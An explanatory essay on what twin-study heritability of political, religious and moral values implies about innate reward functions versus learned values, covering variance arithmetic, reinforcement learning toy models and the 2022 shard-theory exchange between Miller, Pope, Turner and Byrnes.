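# What heritable differences in values show about built-in rewards and learned values, and what follows for AI design

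## Heritability, reward and learned values: the ideas needed

Part of the difference in people's political and religious values is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers have established this mainly by comparing twins and following adopted children. This leaves open whether genes specify conservatism or piety directly, or specify something simpler, such as basic likes and dislikes and a way of learning from them, from which a person acquires these values through experience.

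Most of the terms needed for this question come from two fields. Behaviour genetics studies how psychological differences between people relate to genetic differences between them. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that neuroscientists also use as a model of the brain, studies how a learner changes its behaviour in response to reward. Designers of an artificial learner seldom specify its aims directly. They choose a rule for rewarding it and a procedure for learning, then train it. If human genomes work in a roughly similar way, human beings are an existing example of values that developed from a reward rule and a learning procedure.

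### Heritability as a ratio of variances

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences between its members. The measure of variation is the variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* begins with the simplest version, in which the variance of the observed trait (V_P, for "phenotype") is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part:

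V_P = V_G + V_E

heritability = V_G / V_P

The result lies between 0 and 1. Population geneticists treat the first line as a simplification, because genes and environments do not always contribute separately. The same soil may help one variety of plant and harm another, and plants with genes for large size may send their roots into richer ground. A fuller equation has extra terms for both effects.

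Steven Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, meaning AI built as a general learning system steered by a fixed reward function. His *Heritability: Five Battles* (2025) explains heritability more intuitively, with a thought experiment. If everybody in the world had the same DNA, eye colour would vary much less than it does now, height somewhat less, and native language just as much. So in the world's population, eye colour has high heritability, height has medium heritability, and native language has zero.

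A heritability figure therefore describes a population at a particular time and place. If a new non-genetic source of variation appears, heritability falls even though nobody's genes have changed. Byrnes believes that height is less heritable in countries where many people are malnourished for this reason. The figure also does not apply to individuals. A heritability of 0.5 for religiosity would not mean that half of any one person's faith came from their genes and half from their upbringing. One person's faith can't be divided that way, just as one can't say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

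### How twins yield an estimate

Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that differs between people. In both kinds, the two twins usually grow up together. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs of each kind and calculate the twin correlation, which shows how closely the twins in a pair resemble each other. It is usually written rMZ for identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ for fraternal (dizygotic) twins.

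The standard model divides the variance into three shares. A is the additive genetic share, the sum of many separate genetic effects. C is the shared environment, meaning influences that make children raised in one home more alike. E is the non-shared environment, which is everything non-genetic that makes children raised in one home differ, including chance and errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common. Fraternal twins have all of C in common but only half of A. That gives two equations:

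rMZ = A + C

rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second from the first leaves A/2, so doubling the difference gives A. The other two shares follow, since all three must add up to 1:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose researchers give a questionnaire on some value to a large sample of twins and find rMZ = 0.50 and rDZ = 0.25. Then A = 2 × 0.25 = 0.50, C = 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and E = 0.50. Half the variation is associated with genes, none with the shared home, and half with everything else. These figures are fairly typical. Byrnes, who warns that he is grossly oversimplifying, summarises the results for adults in developed countries as about half A, about half E and almost no C.

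The estimate of A depends on the gap between the two correlations. If fraternal twins had correlated at 0.40, with identical twins still at 0.50, A would drop to 0.20 and C would rise to 0.30, and one would conclude that the home mattered more than the genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses height as an example, where rMZ = 0.95 and rDZ = 0.55 give A = 0.80, C = 0.15 and E = 0.05.

This simple arithmetic depends on strong assumptions. The equal environments assumption is that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins because they know them to be identical. Another assumption is that parents are no more genetically alike than two random members of the population. When people marry partners who are genetically similar to them, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formulas wrongly attribute the extra similarity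 to the shared home. The formulas also leave out non-additive genetic effects, which occur when the effect of a combination of gene variants differs from the sum of their separate effects. Douglas Falconer, the geneticist the formulas are named after, rejected them as inadequate for this reason.

### What the number of arms and divorce have in common

Two examples, both of which Byrnes uses, guard against the most common misreadings of heritability.

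Heritability concerns only the variation in a trait, so a trait can depend entirely on genes and still have a heritability close to zero. For example, genes direct the growth of human arms, but the number of arms a person has is hardly heritable. Almost everyone has two, and most of those who have fewer lost an arm by accident. If everyone had the same DNA, the variation in number of arms would shrink only a little. The same must hold for values. If the human genome makes nearly all parents care about their children, a twin study could not detect this, because twin studies examine differences between people and there would be little genetic variation in how much parents care.

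Divorce, by contrast, is heritable even though no stretch of DNA contains a plan for it. It is a legal procedure that some societies have not had, yet heritability estimates from Australian, Swedish and American twins range from 15% to 53%. The genes evidently act through characteristics that people bring to a marriage. In the early twin study *Genetic Influence on Risk of Divorce* (1992), McGue and Lykken found that the two spouses' family backgrounds contributed independently to a couple's risk, and inferred that divorce may largely result from what each partner brings to the union. Genetic risk of mental illness seems to be one of the things partners bring. Rutgers' *Genetic Risk for Mental Health Issues Is Linked to Higher Divorce Rates* describes a later analysis of millions of Swedish marital histories, in which divorced people had a higher genetic risk of conditions such as depression,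 anxiety and substance use disorders than people in stable marriages. The pattern held when the researchers excluded anyone who showed signs of having developed the disorder in question. Such a disposition exists in every society, but it can lead to divorce only where the law allows it, so the heritability of divorce is zero where the law forbids it altogether.

Genes can even affect outcomes through other people's prejudices. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises red-haired children, so their families neglect them and their schools discriminate against them. These children would probably do badly on intelligence tests, and a geneticist who looked only at correlations would identify the genes for red hair as "IQ genes". The correlation would be real and would count towards heritability, but the geneticist couldn't tell from it how red hair lowers scores.

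Estimates of the shared environment's influence (C) can also be misread as measuring the effect of culture. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that the shared environment has little influence on many values. He defined that environment as including everything children share by growing up in the same household and culture. The commenter tailcalled correctly objected that twin studies nearly always compare people within a single culture. An effect that a culture has on everyone in it shifts the average without changing the differences between individuals, so it cannot appear in C. A low C for religiosity among Danish twins would be evidence that growing up in one Danish home rather than another makes little lasting difference, but it would be no evidence about the effect of growing up in Denmark rather than Iran.

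### Three laws and what they leave out

By the end of the twentieth century behaviour geneticists had found the same pattern so often that Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, set it down as three laws in *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000):

1. All human behavioural traits are heritable.
2. Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes have.
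3. A substantial part of the variation in complex behavioural traits goes with neither genes nor families.

In the worked example above, A = 0.50 illustrates the first law, C = 0 illustrates the second, and E = 0.50 illustrates the third. The laws are generalisations from data, and Turkheimer expected people to claim exceptions.

Turkheimer thinks it is a mistake to read the laws as a victory for nature over nurture, because the total contribution of genes is easier to measure than that of the environment. Some people share all their genes and others share half, so researchers can estimate how much genes contribute in total while remaining in "near-perfect ignorance" of how they act. But no two people have shared exactly all, or exactly half, of their experiences. If such "environmental twins" existed, researchers could measure the environment's total contribution just as precisely, and would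 understand just as little about how it works. Years later, in *Jayman on the Three Laws of Behavior Genetics*, Turkheimer still complained about readers who took in the headline that everything is heritable and ignored most of the paper.

He does firmly conclude that resemblance between parents and their biological children is no longer, by itself, evidence that the parents' behaviour had an effect. The children of depressed mothers might have become just as depressed in an adoptive home, and the children of devout parents just as devout.

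Studies of DNA have since added a fourth generalisation. According to *The Fourth Law of Behavior Genetics*, differences in a behavioural trait are usually associated with a great many gene variants, each of which explains only a tiny part of the differences. For example, genes account for about half of the variation in cognitive ability in twin studies, but a single associated variant typically accounts for less than 0.04%, by the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So there is no single gene for conservatism. Hundreds of small effects could still add up to an inborn leaning towards particular beliefs, or to a particular style of learning.

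### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a signal that marks the result as good or bad, and becomes more or less likely to repeat the action. For example, a woman new to a town might buy lunch every working day at either a noodle bar or a bakery.

Her reward function is the rule that turns what happens to her into the signal that strengthens or weakens her behaviour. Warm, salty and sweet food scores well under this rule, and a burnt tongue scores badly. She did not choose the rule and cannot inspect it. Suppose that each bowl of noodles produces a reward of 10. On her first day she knows nothing, so her value estimate for the noodle bar, the reward she has learned to expect there, is 0. After every lunch the estimate moves part of the way towards the reward that she has just received:

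new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The fraction α is her learning rate. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 0 to 1 after one lunch, 1.9 after two and about 6.5 after ten. With α = 0.5, it rises to 5 after one lunch, 7.5 after two and almost 10 after ten. A high rate can be a disadvantage, because a single bad lunch changes the estimate more. If her estimate is 10, one spoiled bowl worth 0 would cut it to 5 at the higher rate, but only to 9 at the lower one.

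Her policy is the rule she uses to choose what to do, given her estimates. If she always chose the place with the higher estimate, she would keep returning to the noodle bar after one good bowl and never discover how good the bakery was. Most learners therefore try the less promising option now and then, and how strongly they are driven to explore is another setting that can differ between them.

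Discounting governs how much a delayed reward counts. The bakery might have a loyalty scheme that gives her a free meal, worth 10, after ten days. With a discount factor of 0.99, each day of delay multiplies a reward's worth by 0.99, so the meal counts for about 9 on the first day. With a factor of 0.8, it counts for about 1, and the scheme will hardly affect her. The learning rate, the discount factor and the drive to explore are examples of learning parameters, the settings of the learning process itself.

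Suppose two sisters live in the town. One may have inherited taste receptors that make the bakery's rye bread unpleasantly bitter, or they may taste the same things but differ in how steeply they discount the future. Either difference could lead them to form opposite habits and defend them with conviction. In a survey of enough twins, lunch preferences would turn out to be heritable, although no genome contains anything about noodle bars. It is much harder to determine whether loyalty to a church or a party can arise in a comparable way, and most of the disagreement is about that.

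A real person can also imagine lunches she has never eaten and judge them. In the discussion under Miller's essay, Byrnes described the brain as a "model-based" reinforcement learner, which learns both how the world works and what is rewarding, and uses this knowledge to weigh plans before acting on them. He called this description an oversimplification but a good starting point.

Byrnes also explained the phrase "learning from scratch", which causes much confusion. A system learns from scratch if its contents are useless until training, even if its large-scale architecture is built in. His example is the convolutional neural network, a type of program for recognising images. Before training, its designers decide which layer connects to which and make it treat neighbouring points of a picture as related, but the strengths of its connections are random numbers, so it cannot recognise anything.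 Byrnes holds that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is similar. Its overall wiring plan is mostly or entirely innate and disposes each region to learn particular types of pattern, but the patterns themselves have to come from experience. The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is therefore compatible with evidence that genes influence its layout, though evidence that it contained detailed, usable knowledge before any experience would refute the claim.

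### Three senses of "value"

Part of the dispute comes from the word "value" itself, which has at least three meanings in it.

In reinforcement learning, a value is an estimate of reward, like the number the woman in the example attaches to the noodle bar. A desire is for something in the world, and it guides plans to bring that thing about. A man may want his grandchildren to prosper after his death, when no reward from their prosperity can reach him. An endorsed principle, such as honesty or obedience to God, is one that people state, defend with reasons, and hold themselves and others to, even when they want to do something else. A smoker who is trying to quit has all three, and they conflict: experience has taught him to expect a good deal of reward from a cigarette, he wants one, and he believes he ought not to smoke.

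When researchers ask twins about politics or religion, the answers mostly concern principles the twins endorse, whereas theories of reward apply first to estimates of reward. An argument from one to the other has to explain how estimates of reward become principles, a step that is easy to miss when both are called "values". Byrnes has repeatedly complained that shard theory, the account of values that Miller attacked, uses "values" for what he would call "desires". His own example is that he likes a certain brand of chocolate, the Charles River, his neighbour Dani and perhaps 5,000 other things. There are not 5,000 genes for these likings, though genes for taste and for a sense of beauty probably contribute to some of them. "Value content" means what a person or system cares about, such as fairness, God or a political cause, as opposed to the process that produced the caring. The term covers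 desires and principles but not estimates of reward.

### The exchange of 2022

The dispute took its present form on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Starting in July 2022, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) published *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on how human values form and what AI researchers might learn from it. Quintin Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. A July essay argued that the genome cannot directly reach the concepts a person learns, and the main statement of the theory followed in September. It describes a value as a "shard", an influence on decisions that past rewards have built up and that becomes active in certain contexts. CHAI's mid-October summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives the example of a friend's smile.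 The smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend, and in time the friend's presence is enough to prompt more visits. Later that month Miller criticised shard theory as a relatively "Blank Slate" view, one on which experience supplies nearly everything in the mind, and argued that the heritability of even abstract moral, political and religious values contradicts it. Pope and Byrnes replied within days. Pope was surprised at the label, since his own rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in any trait, including values. He said that shard theory concerns the mechanisms by which genes can influence values and predicts no particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. Byrnes, whose earlier account of the brain had shaped the theory, said that he found twin studies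 compelling and saw no conflict, because people may differ genetically in their reward functions.

Three positions have come out of this exchange and the older debate about heritability. The first is Miller's view that genes shape the content of values, because evolution gave people many specialised psychological adaptations that reliably develop in a normal human environment. The second, which Pope, Turner and Byrnes hold in different versions, is that genes set reward functions and learning parameters, and people learn the content of their values from these and from experience. The third is that heritability cannot show which of the other two is right, because it is a ratio of variances and carries no information about how a gene influences a value. Much of the support for this third position comes from Turkheimer's reading of his own laws.

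## The case that genes shape the content of values

Geoffrey Miller argues that a few simple pleasures and pains plus an upbringing can't account for what people come to care about. He points to the range of values that twin studies have found to be heritable, from tastes in food to the decision to leave a religion. He also draws on evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind as a collection of adaptations that natural selection favoured because they solved recurring problems, such as finding a mate or avoiding predators. Neither part of his case requires a gene for each opinion.

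### Estimates for particular values

Much twin research on values uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten basic values, including power, achievement, benevolence and security. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (independence, excitement) to conservation (conformity, tradition, security). The other runs from self-transcendence (concern for other people) to self-enhancement (power and success).

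Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, measured eight of these values in 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11 and in their parents. Participants read short descriptions of people, such as someone who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do, and rated how similar they were to each one. Heritability ranged from zero for security to 0.47 for achievement, with an average of 0.26. Correcting for measurement error raised the average to 0.37. For the broad dimensions, heritability was 0.47 (self-transcendence against self-enhancement) and 0.41 (openness against conservation). Because parents took part, the researchers could also estimate how much parents pass on values by means other than genes, which explained about 1% of the variation on average.

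The figures for single values are rough. On achievement, identical twins correlated at 0.49 and same-sex fraternal twins at 0.04. Estimating heritability by doubling the difference would give 0.90, which is impossible because heritability can't exceed the correlation between identical twins. The researchers therefore fitted a model with non-additive genetic effects instead. The sample was also small, with 138 identical pairs. The 95% confidence interval for their correlation, the usual measure of how far chance may have shifted a result, runs from about 0.35 to 0.61.

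Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of Israeli twins at age 7. The children sorted cartoon stickers by how important the pictured goals were to them, and each twin worked with a different experimenter. Heritability was 0.47 for self-enhancement, 0.31 for conservation, 0.29 for self-transcendence and zero for openness to change. The researchers suggest that adults control so much of a 7-year-old's life that an inherited taste for independence has little opportunity to show. With only 62 identical pairs, chance could explain the zero equally well. According to Uzefovsky and colleagues, an earlier study of 271 German pairs, Knafo and Spinath's *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, found heritabilities between 0.28 and 0.55 for the two value dimensions.

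These results are typical. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of human values, reports that identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins for most values in most studies, and that the shared environment generally had a weaker effect than genes. Significant heritability estimates ranged from 0.245 to 0.857. That range overstates the case a little because it leaves out estimates too close to zero to be significant, like the one for openness in Israel.

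Researchers have studied political ideology for longer. Miller's summary figure is about 0.40, but some of the best-known studies, which used versions of the Wilson–Patterson conservatism scale, found more. On this scale, people approve or disapprove of contested subjects such as the death penalty. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* gives the main results. In a large Australian sample, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. In the Virginia 30,000 study of twins and their relatives, heritability was 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. In the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, the figure was 0.56.

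The Minnesota result is especially important because it comes from twins who grew up in different homes. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that if parents pass on culture in the same proportions as genes, family resemblance looks the same whether culture or genes cause it, and only data from separated families can tell the two apart. However, there are never many twins raised apart to study.

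Miller also holds that the home has relatively little influence on many values, but the evidence for this is more mixed. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* studied families with adolescent and young adult twins. It compared two political attitudes, authoritarianism (support for obedience and convention) and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups to rank above others). Genes explained a similar share of the variation in both. Parents had a clear environmental influence on their children's authoritarianism but a negligible one on their social dominance orientation.

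Religion fits his generalisation least well. Uzefovsky and colleagues describe a study by Button and colleagues (2011) that followed adolescents into young adulthood. The heritability of their religious values rose from 0.29 to 0.41, as heritability often does with age. The shared environment still explained more of the variation than genes did in adolescence (0.44) and almost as much in young adulthood (0.37).

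In the Israeli study, children from religious families gave more weight to conservation. The researchers suggest that religion may have produced these values, because young children have little control over their family's religion. But the children also inherited genes from the parents who chose or kept that religion. If religious homes made children value conservation more, that should have made both identical and fraternal twins more alike, yet the estimated effect of the shared environment on conservation was zero. On this point the data seem to support Miller more than the researchers' suggestion, although a sample of that size could easily miss a modest effect.

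Some of the evidence on moral attitudes comes from traits close to moral judgement. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden*, with 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs, estimated the heritability of cooperativeness at 0.38 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.57) and the effect of the shared environment at 0.21. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of people entering adult life, found a heritability of 0.53 for concern about the environment, with a lower bound of 0.43. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a Norwegian study of how strongly people react to injustice, found two distinct heritable motivations, one to be principled and one to be opportunistic.

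The heritability of values is typical of human traits. Polderman and colleagues (2015), whom Miller cites, combined 2,748 papers on more than 14 million twin pairs and found an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 physical and psychological traits. For other species, Miller cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 476 heritability estimates for behaviours such as aggression, exploration and parenting. The average was 0.24, and it was as high in invertebrates as in vertebrates. He expects the true figure to be higher, because animal behaviour is hard to measure reliably and unreliable measurement lowers the estimates.

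### What selection can build

A twin study can show that genes affect a value, but not why those genes exist. Miller uses evolution to explain why. Shard theorists had argued that a genome can't specify which neurons in an adult brain will represent an abstract idea, such as death, and so can't attach a fear to it directly. Miller replied that it doesn't need to. A new gene variant builds a slightly different version of some organ, and if that version works better, the variant spreads. Hearts and retinas develop reliably this way, without the genome having any information about the finished organ, and he sees no reason why the brain systems behind human wants should be an exception. He thinks a scientist's inability to imagine how genes would produce a fear of death reflects the limits of the scientist's imagination, not of what genes can do.

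A genome also doesn't have to encode every detail of an adaptation. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out that it can leave out whatever the environment reliably supplies. Every child grows up among solid objects that fall when dropped, so genes don't have to encode all of intuitive physics, only a brain that will acquire it from such objects. Miller compares this to the growth of the lungs, which develop properly only in air with the right gases at the right pressure. It would be odd to say that lungs learn their structure from the atmosphere, and Miller thinks it is equally misleading to call a fear or a preference "learned" when selection has shaped a system to develop it in any normal human environment.

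On this view, an adaptation can develop after birth, as adult teeth do. Sexual jealousy appears around puberty, and parental devotion usually appears when there is a child to care for. Both depend on experience, since no one is jealous without a partner or a rival, but evolution could still produce them because most people had that experience.

Miller distinguishes two kinds of blank-slate theory. The mechanistic kind claims that, during development, genes build little of the mind's detailed circuitry and experience fills in the rest. The functional kind is a way of explaining minds through social learning, culture and family, without asking what any part of them evolved to do. Miller thinks shard theory is only somewhat blank-slate in the mechanistic sense, because it allows for innate rewards, and more so in the functional sense. As an example of what the functional approach can miss, he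 says that while researchers assumed people simply learn to be jealous, they overlooked the different functions of jealousy over sex and jealousy over resources or affection, and the differences between men and women in both.

This second charge is fair, since one can describe reward and learning in great detail without asking why a smile is rewarding. But someone who accepted it could fill this gap with an evolutionary account of each innate reward and leave the rest of shard theory unchanged.

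Miller also suspects that selection made the systems that track food, mates, offspring and danger fairly resistant to manipulation by other individuals. If experience could easily rewire what a creature wants, a rival could teach it to give up food, or a suitor could teach it to accept a bad match. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with his own writing on consumer culture, where he describes billions of people spending hours a day on games, television and social media that do nothing for survival or reproduction. The two can be reconciled if the innate rewards stay fixed while businesses find new ways to trigger them. On that account, which Byrnes and Pope could accept, the reward function has resisted manipulation, and people have learned to desire whatever triggers it.

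### From "heritable" to "specified"

The evolutionary argument and the twin evidence also support each other less than they seem to, because the argument is mainly about what all normal people have in common and the evidence is only about how they differ. If many genes build a system, variation in those genes will probably make the system vary, so we would expect heritable differences if Miller is right. But they support his view only to the extent that we wouldn't expect them otherwise.

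Turner gives the example of mathematical skill, which is heritable even though the genome hardly contains any mathematics. Our ancestors were not selected for algebra, and Turner doubts that genes could specify it if they had been. He suggests that genes may instead affect how well learning works in the brain areas that usually come to handle mathematics, or how those areas are wired before learning begins. He expects similar explanations for inherited differences in human biases. One could reply on Miller's behalf that mathematics draws on older abilities, such as judging quantities and distances, which selection may well have shaped. The inherited contribution would then be more specialised than a general ability to learn, but genes still wouldn't specify mathematics itself.

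There are plenty of similar cases, including Miller's 2012 twin study on the heritability of talking and texting on smartphones. In *The winding roads to adulthood*, media use had a heritability of 0.51 (interval 0.48 to 0.55), practically the same as concern for the environment. Nobody would infer that human genes contain instructions about media, so the similar figure for environmental concern can't by itself show that they contain instructions about nature. *Born to Fear the Machine?* uses the twin method to study negative attitudes towards AI agents and how they relate to moral preferences and sensitivity to being wronged. Since no ancestral population encountered an AI agent, any heritability in these attitudes must come from some older or more general disposition.

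Several researchers describe the link between genes and values as indirect. Hatemi (2010) concluded that genes play a role in political attitudes "however indirectly". Kandler and colleagues suggest that the inherited part of values may be a set of core motives, such as getting along with others and getting ahead of them, from which values and then political attitudes develop under social and cultural influence. DNA studies offer some support for an indirect link. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) used a score that adds up many gene variants associated with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distress. The score's association with people's values rose and fell around Schwartz's circle as his model predicts. The simplest reading is that an anxious temperament makes some values more attractive, though the same variants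 might influence temperament and values separately.

Miller's own descriptions often fit this picture, because they describe differences in reward functions. He says that aggression in animals reflects how rewarding it is to attack, and exploration how rewarding it is to investigate new places. Similarly, he says that extraverts find company and activity more rewarding than other people do. When he argues for something more specific, he sometimes stretches the word "value" to cover it. For example, he counts the secondary eyes of jumping spiders, which point backwards and detect predators, as a built-in fear of death. These eyes help keep spiders alive, but they aren't something the spider cares about, and they don't explain how a person comes to dread dying.

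The heritability of values therefore doesn't establish that genes specify their content. But it is strong evidence against the theory that everyone is born with the same few drives and the same way of learning, and that all differences in values come from experience. If that theory were true, identical twins would have more similar values than fraternal twins only because genes affect other traits, such as height, looks and health, and because of how people respond to those traits. Such effects exist, but they are unlikely to explain the results for conservatism, cooperativeness and achievement alike. The variation is also unlikely to come from a single inherited difference, such as a stronger or weaker response to all rewards. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the inherited differences in how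 people attach to those close to them are distinct from the inherited differences behind their political personality, although both overlap genetically with trust and altruism.

Miller took shard theory to be something like this cruder theory, partly because Pope and Turner had called the innate reward circuitry "crude". Neither of them defended that reading. Pope, who already expected genes to account for about half the variation in values, asked why anyone would suppose that reward circuitry is the same in all people. He pointed out that foxes must have differed in theirs, or breeders could not have selected tame ones. Byrnes said that he wouldn't have used the word "crude". Turner agreed that evolution had selected for minds that tend to care more about their own group, and denied only that genes can specify a circuit that responds only to an abstract thought such as death. By the end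 of their exchange, Miller thought that he and Turner broadly agreed on most points, but they still differed on how much an account of development can reveal about what evolution can build. Byrnes acknowledged that he did not yet know what kind of innate reward could make one person more receptive to authoritarianism than another.

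## The case that genes set rewards and learning, and values are learned

Steven Byrnes holds two beliefs that many people think are incompatible. The first is that people's personalities depend considerably on their genes and very little on how their parents raised them, leaving aside cases such as severe abuse. The second is that people acquire their beliefs, goals and preferences within their lifetimes, through reinforcement learning that starts from random settings. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he argues that the second belief naturally leads to the first. He thinks they seem opposed mainly because of an old academic quarrel between evolutionary psychology, which people associate with the first belief, and the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, which they associate with the second. Skinner explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it.

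### How different rewards could produce different values

Byrnes assumes that people inherit different reward functions. In his account, each person meets various people and ideas, and tries out different ways of living, thinking and relating to others. The ways that their reward function scores highly become stronger, and the others fade. After enough years, most people have settled into habits and opinions that suit them. Identical twins have nearly the same reward function, so they tend to settle into similar habits and opinions. A twin study will then find these heritable, although each twin learned them.

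In his reply to Miller, Byrnes imagined a girl called Alice whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas attractive to her. If she is sheltered and never hears such ideas as a child, she won't be authoritarian then. By adulthood she will have read more, met more people and lived in more places, so she will probably have come across the ideas and liked them.

This account predicts that heritability will rise with age, as it often does. Miller argued that shard theory predicts the opposite. If genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience does the rest, genetic influence should weaken as experience accumulates. Pope replied that the reward system keeps acting throughout life. An artificial learner behaves randomly at first, so its reward function initially has no effect on its behaviour, and the effect grows with training. Byrnes added that the innate reward function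 changes as the body matures, for example when sex drive increases at puberty. However, rising heritability also fits Miller's view that some adaptations develop late, so it doesn't favour either side.

In Byrnes's model, the brain evaluates the thought it is having at the moment, which may be a plan with imagined consequences, rather than calculating which way of life will bring the most reward. He would predict whether someone will take cocaine by asking whether the thought of taking it appeals to them when it comes to mind. They might expect to enjoy the drug and still find the thought repellent.

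### A party and a library

A toy model with invented numbers shows how a learned choice can be heritable. Each agent has two reward weights, one for company and one for quiet. Half the agents are sociable, with a weight of 3 for company and 1 for quiet, and the other half are retiring, with those weights reversed. Parents pair up at random, and each agent copies both weights from one randomly chosen parent.

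The agents can go to a party, which offers 2 units of company and no quiet, or to a library, which offers 2 units of quiet and no company. A visit pays:

reward = (company weight × company) + (quiet weight × quiet)

A sociable agent therefore gets a reward of 3 × 2 = 6 at the party and 1 × 2 = 2 at the library. A retiring agent gets 2 at the party and 6 at the library. Each agent tries both places once and then keeps going to the one that gave it more reward. Suppose also that one agent in ten has bad luck on its first visit to the place that would have suited it, gets no reward there, and settles on the other place.

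As a result, 90% of sociable agents and 10% of retiring agents choose the party. If the party counts as 1 and the library as 0, the average choice is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The averages for the two types are 0.9 and 0.1, each 0.4 from the overall average, so the variance associated with the inherited weights is 0.4² = 0.16. The heritability of the choice is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64.

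A twin study would find the same figure. Identical twins always have the same weights, and their choices correlate at 0.64. Fraternal twins copy the same parent half the time, and theirs correlate at 0.32. This gives A = 2 × (0.64 − 0.32) = 0.64 and C = 0, even though nothing in the agents' genes refers to parties or libraries.

Now suppose the library closes, so agents can only go to the party or stay at home. Staying at home gives every agent a reward of 1, while the party gives sociable agents 6 and retiring agents 2, so both types now prefer the party. One agent in ten of each type has a bad first party and stays at home from then on. Differences in who goes to the party are now due only to luck, so the heritability of going is zero. The agents' genes and reward weights have not changed. Retiring agents still enjoy the party less, but their behaviour no longer shows this.

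### Parents as part of the training environment

Byrnes argues that learning from reward doesn't give parents great power over their children's values, even though parents give out praise and punishment, because the reward function is in the child's own brain. Praise is one of many events that this function evaluates, and a child may find it pleasant, unimportant or even unpleasant. He sees parents as part of the child's training environment, like human opponents hired to play against a Go program that learns only from those games. The opponents influence which positions the program encounters, and so what it learns, but they don't determine what counts as winning.

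He also compares how accurately innate rewards and parents' praise are targeted. If a child enjoys defiant thoughts, every such thought brings that reward, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Parents who want to encourage obedience can praise the child a few times a day, can't see what the child is thinking, and will sometimes praise a child who has just misbehaved in secret. But Byrnes doesn't know what innate reward would make defiance enjoyable, and calls the answer "convoluted and currently-unknown-to-Science". The comparison explains why such a reward would outweigh parents' praise, but it isn't evidence that children have it.

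His argument is stronger for motives that are easier to establish. In a discussion of *Nature less than nurture for AIs*, an essay on whether one could raise an AI like a child, he pointed out that adults rarely have to force children to play with one another. Most children want to, and he attributed this to a drive to play that other young animals also have. He then imagined an AI living in the same loving home as a human child. It wanders around the house until it finds a chessboard, then spends the next ten years playing chess against itself and learns nothing else.

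Children do adopt many values from other people, but *Heritability: Five Battles* emphasises that they select whom to copy. Young children tend to admire their parents to some extent, but later they usually admire them less and their friends more. Byrnes sees an evolutionary reason for children to resist indoctrination. As the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in the 1970s, the evolutionary interests of parents and children overlap but differ, so a child who let its parents decide everything it wanted would sometimes act against its own interests.

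The main evidence that parents have little lasting influence comes from studies of adoption and of twins raised apart. According to Byrnes, adoptive siblings are hardly more alike as adults than strangers are, and Bouchard and colleagues found in 1990 that identical twins raised apart had personalities about as similar as those of identical twins raised together. These findings concern personality more than values, and they apply only to the kinds of homes studied, few of which involved extreme poverty or neglect. They also don't show why parents have so little influence, since either innate rewards or Miller's evolved adaptations would explain it.

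### Does learning continue?

Parents who can't control a child's reward function might still have a permanent influence if people stopped learning values when they grew up. Byrnes calls this the "learn-then-get-stuck" story, in which children acquire habits of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. He contrasts it with the "continuous learning" story, in which children learn what suits them in their parents' company, then among friends, and later as adults. In this second story, the reward function is innate throughout, but it has different things to evaluate in adult life.

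Byrnes mainly believes the second story and gives three pieces of evidence. The first is that parenting can affect how children think and behave, but the effects fade as they grow up. He recalls this from the literature and gives no figure. The study of religious values by Button and colleagues only partly supports this claim, since the influence of the shared environment fell a little by young adulthood but was still large.

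Byrnes's second piece of evidence is that cultures change faster than generations replace one another. Americans' attitudes to same-sex marriage changed within a few decades, and in the mid-twentieth century most American mothers gave up breastfeeding within one generation. Byrnes exaggerates when he writes that almost nobody in the United States opposes same-sex marriage now, but many adults certainly changed their minds, which they couldn't have done if their values had been fixed in childhood. His other examples, Facebook and mobile phones, are weaker, because a person can start using a new technology without caring about anything new.

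Finally, Byrnes mentions that people can behave very differently with their families than with their friends. This is evidence that people's behaviour depends on who they are with, though both patterns might date from childhood.

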